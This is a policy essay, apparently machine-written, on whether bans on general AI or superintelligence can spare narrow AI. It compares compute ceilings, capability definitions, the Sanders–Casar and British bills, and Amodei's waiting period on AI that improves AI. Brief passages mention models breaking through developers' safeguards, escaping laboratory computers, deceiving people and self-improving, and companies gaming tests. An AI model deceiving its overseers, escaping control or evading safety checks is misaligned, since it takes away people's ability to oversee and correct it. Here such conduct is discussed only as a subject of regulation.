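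Drafters can also draw the line cautiously and accept that it will cover some harmless systems. The burden depends on how many useful systems are close to the line. A cautious line would affect few narrow scientific models if drawn among the very largest training runs, but it would affect the medical assistant, the coding agent and many others if drawn among products built on language models.

A vague law can still work if it applies to a few large developers who can get a decision in advance. A vague ban is nearly unworkable if thousands of companies have to interpret it for themselves, or if it says only that a system must not be capable of causing extinction.

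## Proposals to ban general AI and spare narrow AI

Most people who want to ban general AI want to keep much of the rest of AI. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who co-wrote the main American bill against superintelligence, told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he was excited about possible "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Alex Sobel, who introduced a similar bill in Britain, told Parliament that AI promised vast benefits for science and medicine but that "superintelligent AI is different", according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

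Supporters of these bans argue that the worst dangers come from a few properties, such as pursuing goals without supervision or improving other AI. A system that detects fractures in X-rays has none of these, so a law that targets them should not affect it. But supporters disagree about which properties matter, and the choice of properties determines how many useful systems would also be banned.

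### Autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre made one of the fullest cases that general AI can be separated from narrow AI. Aguirre is a physicist who helps lead the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. He reads "AGI" as "autonomous general intelligence" and argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at tasks).

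AlphaFold is very competent, but it is narrow and runs only when someone gives it a protein sequence. A self-driving car is competent and autonomous but can only drive. A chatbot that answers a question and then waits for the next one is competent and general but has little autonomy. Aguirre would allow all of these, with stricter rules for systems that are strong in more of the three properties: competence, generality and autonomy. He argues that systems strong in all three would be the hardest to control and the best suited to replacing people, while tools without that combination could provide most of what people want from AI.

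This would do much less unintended harm than a ban on general AI. The hospital's letter-writing program runs on a general model, but it only drafts text for a doctor to check, so the hospital could keep it.

Autonomy is easy to add to an AI system. A program of a few hundred lines can feed a chatbot's answers back to it, give it a web browser and keep it working until it finishes a job. Companies already sell coding agents built in roughly this way. A customer could therefore turn a permitted system into a forbidden one. Aguirre's other measures partly deal with this. He would cap computing power and make developers of systems strong in all three properties liable for harm even if they had not been negligent. Liability would give a company a reason to stop its customers from adding autonomy. But a regulator would still have to decide how much autonomy is too much, and today's coding agents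 may already have too much.

Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, and his colleagues proposed a 20-year ban on superintelligence in *A Narrow Path*. They would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems, can break out of the computers they run on, or have abilities nobody can bound in advance. They would also use licences to keep any system from becoming superhuman across general tasks.

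Only the licensing rule requires a judgement about generality. The rule against breaking out would also apply to a narrow hacking program that copied itself between computers, which seems right if the aim is to prevent AI that people can't control. The rule against AI improving AI is riskier for useful tools, because engineers have long used simple programs to choose settings for neural networks, and a carelessly drafted rule could forbid such programs.

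### Dividing AI by agency

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks, would allow a system to be extremely general as long as it isn't an agent, meaning something that pursues goals in the world. In 2025 he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without trying to change it. One part would produce theories that could explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, and would give a probability with each answer. In simplified form, the calculation is

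$$P(a \mid q, D)=\sum_T P(a \mid q, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

where $a$ is a possible answer to the question $q$, $D$ is the data and $T$ is a theory. The system works out how likely the answer would be if each theory were true, then averages the results, giving more weight to theories that the data support.

Suppose someone asks whether a robot's planned action would seriously hurt a person. One theory, with a probability of 70 per cent, puts the chance of harm at 1 per cent. A rival theory, with a probability of 30 per cent, puts it at 40 per cent. A system that trusted only the likelier theory would report a 1 per cent risk. Averaging gives

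$$0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.127$$

or nearly 13 per cent, which might be a good reason to stop the robot. Bengio and his colleagues suggest using Scientist AI in this way, as a guardrail that blocks other systems' risky actions. They also hope that it would speed up research by proposing explanations and experiments.

Scientist AI resembles the "Oracle AI" that Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed ten years earlier. A ban on general AI would forbid Scientist AI, because it would need to know about almost everything. Aguirre's combined test would probably allow it. A ban on all agents, by contrast, would cover narrow systems such as trading algorithms and self-driving cars. Bengio worries mainly about highly capable agents, so a law based on his argument would also need a capability test.

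People could turn Scientist AI into an agent almost as easily as they can turn a chatbot into one. They could ask it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, report what happened and ask again. The company running the system could block such questions, but it couldn't stop someone who had stolen the weights. It is also unclear whether such a system could compete with ordinary models. Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in 2025 to try to build one.

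Bengio doesn't think Scientist AI removes the need for a ban. He and Geoffrey Hinton joined a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely. Sanders used this call to justify his earlier bill on data centres. The bill's text is in *AI Data Center Moratorium*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

### Ceilings on training compute

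Autonomy and agency are hard to measure, so several proposals also limit training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international agreements on AI and finds that four set such limits. The four plans come from Aguirre; Miotti and colleagues; Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, who call theirs a "pause button"; and Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who drafted a treaty to prevent superintelligence.

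The table lists the ceilings and shows which of the narrow weather and protein models from the earlier comparison of training compute would exceed them.

| Proposal | Forbidden above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Narrow models over the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | $10^{24}$ | $10^{22}$ | ESM3 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | $10^{25}$ | None given | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | None |
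| Aguirre | $10^{27}$ | $10^{25}$ | None |

The highest ceiling is a thousand times the lowest, but ESM3 is the only narrow model in the comparison that exceeds any of them. It is over the lowest by so little that its developers could have complied by training it slightly less. The next generation of protein models might need considerably more compute. The monitoring that starts at $10^{22}$ FLOP would also apply to the developers of xTrimoPGLM-100B, though they could still train it.

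The ceilings would affect general AI very differently. Grok-3's training compute passed $10^{26}$ FLOP in February 2025, and if the largest training runs have continued to grow 4.6-fold a year, they reached about $10^{27}$ around August 2026. A ceiling at that level would let companies keep training general models about as large as today's. A ceiling of $10^{24}$ would ban training any model with even a hundredth of Grok-3's compute.

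Scher and colleagues also limit further training of existing models to $10^{23}$ FLOP. By the usual rule of thumb, that is enough to train a 400-billion-parameter model on about 42 billion more tokens, far more text than a hospital would need to adapt such a model for its discharge letters.

Aguirre also proposes limiting processing speed to $10^{20}$ operations a second, and Miotti and colleagues propose a limit of $10^{19}$. A computer running at $10^{19}$ would take more than three years to perform $10^{27}$ operations, so in practice the speed limit could be stricter than the ceiling on training.

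### Which ceilings inspectors could enforce

Low ceilings are harder to enforce because a smaller computer can exceed them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites and other methods can find most data centres with at least 10,000 H100 chips if the owner isn't trying to hide them. A site with 10,000 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Inspectors can't rule out the existence of a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

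Suppose each H100 performs $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum. A hundred chips in a container could then reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in under ten months, and 1,000 chips could do it in a month. Reaching $10^{27}$ FLOP would take 10,000 chips about eight years and 100,000 chips more than nine months. A higher ceiling is therefore easier to enforce and restricts fewer narrow systems, but it permits much more powerful general models.

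Existing chips are a further problem. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's finding that it could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. They think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that around a million might remain unaccounted for. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies can make the most advanced ones.

Inspectors would also have to monitor some narrow AI. Scher and colleagues propose that monitoring start at 16 H100s. The 32 older A100s that Subramanian and colleagues used for their weather model are about as powerful as ten H100s, so their laboratory would be below the threshold. A laboratory with twice as many A100s would be above it, and could still make forecasts but would have to keep its chips in a monitored facility.

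Regulators would also have to lower the ceilings as training became more efficient. If efficiency improved 3-fold a year, a ceiling of $10^{27}$ would have to fall to $10^{24}$ after a little over six years. At 60-fold a year, the highest estimate cited earlier, it would have to fall that far in about 20 months. Ceilings that now spare nearly all narrow AI might therefore restrict more of it before a 20-year ban ended.

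### Restricting research

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would restrict research as well as training, to slow this decline. It would forbid work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, including new training algorithms. Of all the proposals, this one addresses the leakage claim most directly, because working on translation would not have exempted the transformer's developers.

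The same rule could also harm a lot of research it isn't aimed at. Subramanian and colleagues wanted better weather forecasts, but their more efficient way of training a transformer might also help someone train a language model. To allow weather research without weakening the ban, an official would have to decide which papers contain ideas that would transfer to general AI, and experts have a poor record of predicting this.

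The draft treaty lets its governing body approve exceptions for narrow AI in fields the body considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Officials could approve a large fracture detector fairly easily. ESM3 would be a harder case because protein design helps medicine but might also help someone make a weapon. Exceptions for training runs would still leave open which discoveries scientists could publish.

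Koopmanschap and Barten do not settle how much restricting research could slow the fall in the compute needed for dangerous AI. A ban on publishing might slow it substantially, since researchers build on each other's work. But a secret project could still use its own discoveries, and algorithms are much harder to monitor than data centres. Scher and colleagues also propose tracking where AI researchers work. This might help officials find such a project, but it would seriously intrude on people who now work on narrow systems.

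### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar combines several of these approaches. They announced it on 3 September 2026, made an important change to the definition, and introduced it on 23 September.

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The press release of 23 September, which the Orlando Advocate republished, instead describes an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

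Suppose a regulator tests a model on 100 kinds of office work, and it does as well as skilled people on 60, better on 30 and worse on 10. The earlier definition would ban the model because it matches or exceeds people on 90 per cent of the tasks, but the later definition would not, because it exceeds them on only 30 per cent. The earlier definition describes something close to AGI, while the later one describes what most people mean by superintelligence.

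Neither definition would cover a chess engine or a protein model, however far it surpassed people at its own task. But the results could depend on which tasks the regulator chose and whether "human" meant an average adult or a leading expert. If a definition omitted easily modified systems, a test of present performance would also miss a model that could become superhuman in most fields after a week of further training.

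Both versions have a second definition, based on what a system could do to humanity. In the summary, it covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the "disempowerment of humanity", and the press release adds the destruction of humanity. Neither wording mentions generality, though a system would probably need many different abilities to do either.

### The pause and the precursor list

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that advanced AI here means systems trained with at least $10^{25}$ operations. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

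None of the specialised scientific models compared earlier reaches $10^{25}$ operations, so their developers could continue during the pause. The pause would stop work on the largest general models, including ones far less capable than superintelligence. Makers of narrow products built on those general models would also have to wait for improved versions.

The greater danger to narrow AI comes from the bill's list of "precursor" characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article by Del Schlangen, explains that the bill defines a precursor as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of them. They include the ability to automate or greatly speed up AI research, and to get around restrictions and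 hack into computers. Roll Call also lists a system's ability to deceive people, modify its own functions and give "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

A narrow system could have some of these characteristics. The drug-design model that proposed chemical weapons in 2022 might count as helping to design them. A program that only searches software for security flaws might count as a hacking tool. A court could decide that neither system "could lead to" superintelligence, but it might decide that having a listed characteristic is enough.

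Schlangen mainly objects that the list already covers today's general models. The sponsors claim in their own press release that AI models can hack into computers and "automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Schlangen points out that automating research is enough for the list to cover a model, even if people could dispute whether doubling the speed counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

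The sponsors could say that this is intended. Casar said in the press release that the bill would "immediately halt other dangerous AI capabilities", including the capacity for AI to develop new AI in place of people. The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a model after changing it. The ability to do AI research would be hard to remove, because a model that programs well can help with that research. Removing that ability could also remove much of what makes a coding agent useful to a bank or a weather service.

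### Penalties and prospects

People who break the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Reason, the criminal penalties also apply to people who act recklessly. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as legal action that permanently dissolves the company.

Recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. That standard could discourage small developers of narrow AI more than the pause would. For example, the developers of the drug-design model HybridMolGen acknowledged that their method could produce toxic compounds. If the precursor list covered their model, a prosecutor might cite that as evidence that they knew the risk. Other developers might then decide it is safer not to investigate or discuss the risks of their own tools. A clear exemption for drug design that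 follows specified precautions would help.

The bill is unlikely to pass in the current Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, a report by the Associated Press, though several employees of leading AI companies support it. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

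Reason reports that in November Casar called for a separate, narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. The September bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it. The narrower bill would do less harm to drug-design software and ordinary chatbots, but it would have to distinguish an AI that designs its successor from the routine use of software to test and tune a network.

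### The British bill

Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted, defines the AI systems it targets by the threat they pose to the state. The definition quoted by Pinsent Masons covers systems that could seriously damage British security through their capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. The bill would create criminal offences punishable by large fines or imprisonment, and impose monitoring and limits on precursors to superintelligence. It would also require the government to seek a global ban.

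This wording would spare a fracture detector, a weather model or a translation program. It might cover a narrow program that could do nothing except shut down police communications. Someone worried about national security would probably want that program covered, but covering it makes the title misleading, since the program isn't superintelligent.

Under the bill, officials would have to predict what a system could do before it does it. A model might be able to undermine the government only if it gained access to military networks or if thousands of copies worked together. Officials could easily underestimate such a model if they tested one copy in a closed laboratory, but if they considered every imaginable misuse, the bill might also cover ordinary general models. The bill is unlikely to become law, because private members' bills rarely get enough parliamentary time without government support.

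### Would a ban stop useful progress?

Critics, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argue that bans like these would stop useful progress. This argument combines the objection that a ban would also hit narrow AI with the objection that general AI is itself useful, so society would lose something even if every narrow system survived.

The higher compute ceilings would protect specialised scientific models fairly well from a ban on general AI, but not narrow products that depend on general models. Aguirre's proposal would protect many of these products by permitting general models that aren't autonomous, while the precursor list in the Sanders and Casar bill could remove the models they run on. The list could also cover some narrow design tools that no compute ceiling would restrict.

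No exemption for narrow AI can answer the second objection. Suppose a much more capable general model would have found a new antibiotic five years sooner than specialised tools. A successful ban would delay the antibiotic, even if it carefully protected those tools. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, but think this is worth it because they consider the race to superintelligence more dangerous. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could agree with them about where to draw the line between narrow and general AI and still oppose the ban.

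It is uncertain how much benefit would be lost by banning general AI. The success of specialised weather and protein models supports Aguirre's hope that tools can provide most of the benefits, but the recent olympiad results in mathematics count against it. Capping training runs near the size of today's largest would give up less than a complete halt, because companies could keep improving general models by other means.

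### Could anyone apply the definitions?

Some argue that nobody can define general AI because no stable boundary separates finished narrow systems from finished general ones. This argument can support the claim that a ban would also catch narrow AI, since cautious officials would interpret a vague ban broadly. It can also support the claim that a ban would fail to stop general AI, since companies would interpret it narrowly and continue building general AI under another name.

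The compute limits avoid most of this uncertainty because they don't try to identify general AI directly, although a company might miscount its compute or lie about it. This seems a reasonable compromise at $10^{25}$ FLOP, but much less reasonable if the ceiling later has to fall to $10^{22}$ FLOP.

The definitions based on capability need more work. Sanders and Casar could specify which tests to use, which group of humans to compare against, and how many domains count as "most". Aguirre would need similar thresholds for autonomy. Such thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and companies would try to stay just below them. Regulators could respond by testing models before release and updating the tests. But it would be hard to justify a 20-year prison sentence for someone who misjudged a test that officials had changed a month earlier.

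The precursor list is in some ways easier to apply, because testers can ask a model to break into a practice computer or design an experiment and see what it does. But they can't test whether something "could lead to" superintelligence. The rule would be clearer if it dropped that phrase and set a threshold for each listed ability.

### Would narrow research carry the field forward?

Other critics rely on the leakage claim and expect narrow AI research, which would remain legal, to defeat a ban on general AI. They assume the ban would leave narrow research free enough to flourish.

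Compute ceilings only partly solve this problem, because better training methods would let people build more capable models without exceeding the limit. Regulators could lower the ceiling to compensate, but that would create the problems for enforcement and narrow AI described above.

Rules against using AI to improve AI would block a particularly fast route to better methods, but they would not stop a human researcher from discovering a better method while working on translation. Of these proposals, only the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues seriously tries to prevent such discoveries, and it does so by restricting narrow research.

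A supporter of a ban could reasonably accept some leakage. If the largest laboratories stopped, progress toward general AI would probably slow greatly, even if useful papers continued to appear. A ten-year delay might give researchers time to learn how to control advanced systems. This argument is weaker for a permanent ban, because even slow leakage could eventually put general AI within reach of a small group.

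Leakage across borders could be faster. If only the United States banned advanced AI, a foreign laboratory could use American research on narrow systems and hire people who had lost their jobs because of the ban. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The American and British bills would both require the government to seek such an agreement, but neither would delay the domestic ban until one was reached.

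## Rules that do not depend on the divide

In principle, legislators can regulate AI without deciding whether a system is narrow or general. They can base rules on what people use AI for, which companies build it, whether a system can do certain dangerous things, or how developers use AI in their own research.

### Rules on uses

A law on tenant screening can require landlords to avoid discrimination and to give rejected applicants the reasons, whether a landlord uses a simple scoring formula or asks a chatbot to rank the applicants. Colorado took this approach in a 2024 law that set requirements for developers of "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and housing.

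Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that governments usually target uses and their consequences. They think narrow and general systems differ greatly, and they see this as a reason not to write rules for general models as such. Hiring and credit-scoring tools both help someone make a decision, so they raise similar worries about fairness. A language model, by contrast, can rank job applicants, invent a children's story or draft a legal brief, and each of these can go wrong in a different way. A rule for the whole model has to rely on something all its uses share, such as training compute, which reveals little about any particular harm.

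Companies can also design around a technical rule. European law on genetically modified crops covered plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations. Wang and colleagues write that the resulting crops may be at least as risky as those the law covered. They also worry that a compute threshold would catch harmless work such as climate modelling. This is less of a concern for weather models, since GraphCast used about a ten-thousandth of the compute that triggers the European rules on systemic risk.

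They would still accept technical proxies as a last resort, under three conditions:

1. A rule on uses or harms is demonstrably impractical.
2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the technical rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear safety meets the first condition, because a law that took effect only after a meltdown would come too late. For the second, one proposal would require image generators to block fake sexual images of real people, a well-documented harm that takes seconds to cause and is hard to undo.

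A ban on superintelligence easily meets the first condition, but people disagree about the second. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little or no history for estimating the probability of catastrophic risks, but conclude that these risks call for preventive technical rules.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly against restricting AI development and say governments should concentrate on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the customer will use it for marketing or fraud, but an email provider can look at the sender and the links and block the message. They also think keeping powerful models in a few hands is fragile, because a single leak would defeat the policy and leave everyone else unprepared. Patching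 software and tightening laboratory security help whether the threat comes from a narrow system, a general one or a person without AI.

Resilience works best against harms that start small, because people can learn from the first cases. It offers much less protection against a system that gains lasting control before anyone understands what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a sudden loss of control is unlikely, and much of their policy argument depends on that judgment.

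Some of the harms people fear could also happen before anyone uses a system for a regulated purpose. A thief could copy a model's weights before the model goes on sale, or a model could break out of a laboratory's computers during testing. A law on medicine or hiring would not yet apply. Common Dreams (2026) reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had broken through safeguards set by their developers, so the danger is not purely theoretical.

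Rules on uses also depend partly on the divide. New Mexico legislators proposed a bill requiring disclosure of the sources of a system's data and the "factors in the data" behind its output. The makers of a fracture detector could probably comply, but the maker of a language model could not usefully list the factors behind a discharge letter. Responsibility is also harder to assign for a general tool. The fracture detector's makers know what hospitals will do with it, but the maker of a general tool can't foresee every use, and courts rarely hold it liable for those it couldn't foresee. Telephone companies, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone.

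### Rules on companies

Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a company because of its size or spending, and can cover its conduct as a whole. The company might have to protect all its model weights from theft or let employees report dangers without losing their jobs. Bank supervisors similarly examine how a bank manages risk rather than approving every loan.

Someone has to decide which companies are large enough. Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked experts for advice on governing AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed a bill on frontier models. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that legislators decide what a rule should achieve before choosing what to measure, such as training compute or the number of people who use a model. It also recommends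 that governments be able to replace a measure that stops working, as well as adjust the threshold.

One of their own examples shows why that might be necessary. They list Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the notable frontier models of March 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters would take

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 10^{13}) = 9.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

to train on 50 trillion tokens, which is a very large amount of text. A threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP would miss it by a factor of ten.

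California's law on frontier AI, which Newsom signed in September 2025, bases its requirements on compute and revenue. A developer that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations must publish basic information about it and report serious safety incidents. If the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, the developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure.

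Revenue is easy to check, because accountants already audit it. Counting affiliates' revenue stops a company from avoiding the rules by moving its riskiest project into a small subsidiary. But revenue doesn't show what a company is building. If a law relied on revenue alone, Google's weather forecasters would have the same duties as its chatbot developers. Some of those duties, such as protecting employees who report dangers, would be easy for the forecasters to meet, but others, such as testing every model for its ability to deceive people, would waste their time.

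California avoids this by covering only "foundation models", which the law defines partly by their "generality of output". The weather team is exempt only because legislators put the distinction between narrow and general AI back into the law.

The opposite problem is that a small company's general model can escape some or all of the rules. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, raised billions of dollars before it had a product to sell. A company like that could train a frontier model before earning any revenue. In California it would still have the basic duties if it used more than $10^{26}$ operations, but it would not have to publish the plan for catastrophic risks. If it found a way to train an equally capable model with less compute than that, it would have no duties under the law.

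A test based on spending on AI research would cover a well-funded start-up and a car company that spent billions on self-driving software, but it would miss a small group with a much cheaper method. Entity-based rules are therefore most useful while only a few companies can afford frontier training.

### Rules on measured capabilities

A law can instead list dangerous abilities and impose duties on any system that has one. Testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer, or to plan laboratory work with a harmless stand-in for a dangerous virus. If the model reached a score set in advance, the developer would have to add safeguards, inform the government or delay the release. The same rule would apply to a program that could only hack and to a chatbot that could hack and do many other things.

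Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory testing of frontier models in June 2026. He compared the models to cars, aircraft and medicines, and wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed the tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Anthropic released a legislative proposal on testing alongside Amodei's essay.

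Capability tests have a clear advantage for dangerous narrow systems, such as the drug-design model that generated designs for chemical weapons. They may work better on narrow systems than on general ones. Wang and colleagues point out that testers of a narrow system know its task and the inputs it will receive, so two teams can run the same test and compare results. A general model has no single task, and the questions in standard tests are often unlike what people use it for.

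Tests can also miss rare successes. Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task once in every 200 attempts, and testers try 100 times. The chance that they see no success is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{200}\right)^{100} \approx 0.61$$

so the model would probably pass. If 10,000 people then tried once each, about 50 would succeed. Testers can reduce this problem by making many more attempts, or by checking whether the model can complete the separate steps of a task it rarely finishes.

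Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reject regulating AI model by model. According to Common Dreams, they argue that nobody can reliably determine what dangers a model might pose in future, so official approval could give companies an excuse to continue dangerous work. This is a serious objection to treating a passed test as proof of safety. It is a weaker objection to blocking a release after a failed test, because a model that has broken into a practice computer is clearly able to do so.

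Companies might also follow such a rule in form only. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi doubts that anyone can specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law while keeping its own separate policy.

Regulators would still have to decide which systems to test. Testing every fracture detector for hacking ability would be pointless, but exempting narrow systems would bring back the problem of defining them. Testing only models trained with more than a set amount of compute would exempt most narrow systems, including the dangerous drug-design tools. A better option may be to choose tests based on the training data, so that a model trained on protein sequences gets a biology test and a model trained on code gets a hacking test. Developers know what data they used,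 even when they can't say how general the model is.

### Rules on activities

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlines a possible law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and "pacing the frontier". Amodei rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he fears authoritarian states would build powerful AI first.

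The risk assessments would take place before release, each time a company began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Outside evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. The last principle would bar companies from training or deploying models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) says in *AI* that the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

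The speed limit regulates an activity. A company that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to make future frontier models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Under a 60-day rule, a company that finished a model on 1 March could not use it to develop a successor until 30 April, though its engineers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The waiting period itself would not stop a hospital from using the new model for discharge letters, or a weather service from using it to improve a forecasting program.

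Amodei wants to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. He thinks this may soon be possible. The waiting period would give people time to study each model before it contributed to the next one.

A waiting period would probably not delay progress by much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, because researchers would keep working with a model only slightly worse. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The two estimates are not independent, because Lifland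 works at the AI Futures Project, whose model of AI progress Gould and Bostock also used. Both depend on very uncertain assumptions about how quickly AI can speed up research.

Lifland thinks the idea is promising but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States negotiates with China. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, told reporters that the proposed periods would still let companies get dangerously close to full self-improvement.

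### Can regulators isolate AI research?

The use of AI in AI research is also a matter of degree, as Amodei acknowledges. Companies have long used AI to filter data and speed up the calculations on their chips. By May 2026 Claude was writing most of the code that Anthropic merged, so a rule against any use of AI in AI research would affect nearly everything the company does.

Individual tasks can be hard to classify. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the examples of an employee being asked to fix a broken export button or to investigate why a network slows down under heavy load. Fixing the button has nothing to do with training a better model. A faster network might help customers, but it might also help the company train the next model.

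The waiting period partly avoids this difficulty because it applies to one new model for a fixed time. A company could keep the model away from all engineers who work on frontier training, without having to judge each task. An inspector would then check who had access to the model and when. These questions are much simpler than whether a system is general, and only a few companies would have to answer them.

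Someone would still have to decide whether the new model had "significantly greater capabilities", which again requires capability tests, and to separate research on capability from research on safety. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts safety and security work. But some research advances both capability and safety. For example, training a model on people's judgements of its replies began partly as a way to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots far more useful.

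Anthropic currently draws this line for itself, as *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out. Outside evaluators could check it only if they saw the relevant records. thezvi reports that laboratories have not given evaluators the full access an employee has, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Charlie Bullock of the think tank LawAI agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but doubts Anthropic will support them in practice. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists had backed was an industry draft that would override some state laws and limit the government's power to block dangerous models. This is a reason to distrust the company's promises, but it wouldn't make a waiting period harder to enforce if Congress passed one.

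AI research is probably easier to isolate than generality, at least while it happens inside a few large companies. Isolating it would become harder if capable models were free to download, because a small group could then use one to develop AI without any company controlling access.

### One protein laboratory under four rules

A hypothetical start-up with 60 employees and $20 million in annual revenue trains a protein model with 100 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens, which takes about $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Drug companies will use the model to design medicines, but it might also help someone design a toxin. The table compares the start-up with a large AI company training the same protein model, and with that company training a frontier general model.

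| Rule | Protein model at the start-up | Protein model at the large company | General model at the large company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | Covered only in a regulated use | Covered only in a regulated use | Covered only in a regulated use |
| Company revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Dangerous capabilities | Covered if it has a listed ability | Covered if it has a listed ability | Covered if it has a listed ability |
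| Waiting period | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if significantly more capable |

The revenue rule treats two identical protein models differently, although either could help someone poison people. California's actual law would cover neither, because both were trained with fewer than $10^{26}$ operations and neither is designed to produce general output.

Under a rule on uses, the start-up could train its model freely. Drug regulators would examine any resulting medicine, and a customer who made a toxin as a weapon would break existing law. Wang and colleagues recommend looking at the whole chain of steps between a harmful idea and an attack, including growing, testing and spreading a biological agent. Controls on synthetic DNA target one of these steps, and might be enough if the model only suggests designs. They would offer less protection if the model found a toxin that someone could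 make from ordinary ingredients.

The waiting period would let both developers use the newest general model to write code for their protein models, since a protein model is not a frontier general model. This could create a loophole at the large company, where engineers could ask the new model to speed up the protein team's training code, then use the faster code to train the next general model. An evaluator would have to track the code from one team to the other.

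Only the capability rule could cover the start-up's model before anyone used it. To apply it, testers would need a safe way to measure whether the model can design toxins. They could ask the model to redesign a harmless protein and check in a laboratory how often the redesigned versions work, but this might not predict how well it would design toxins. A company with 60 employees may have nobody qualified to run such a test, so a government laboratory would probably have to do it.
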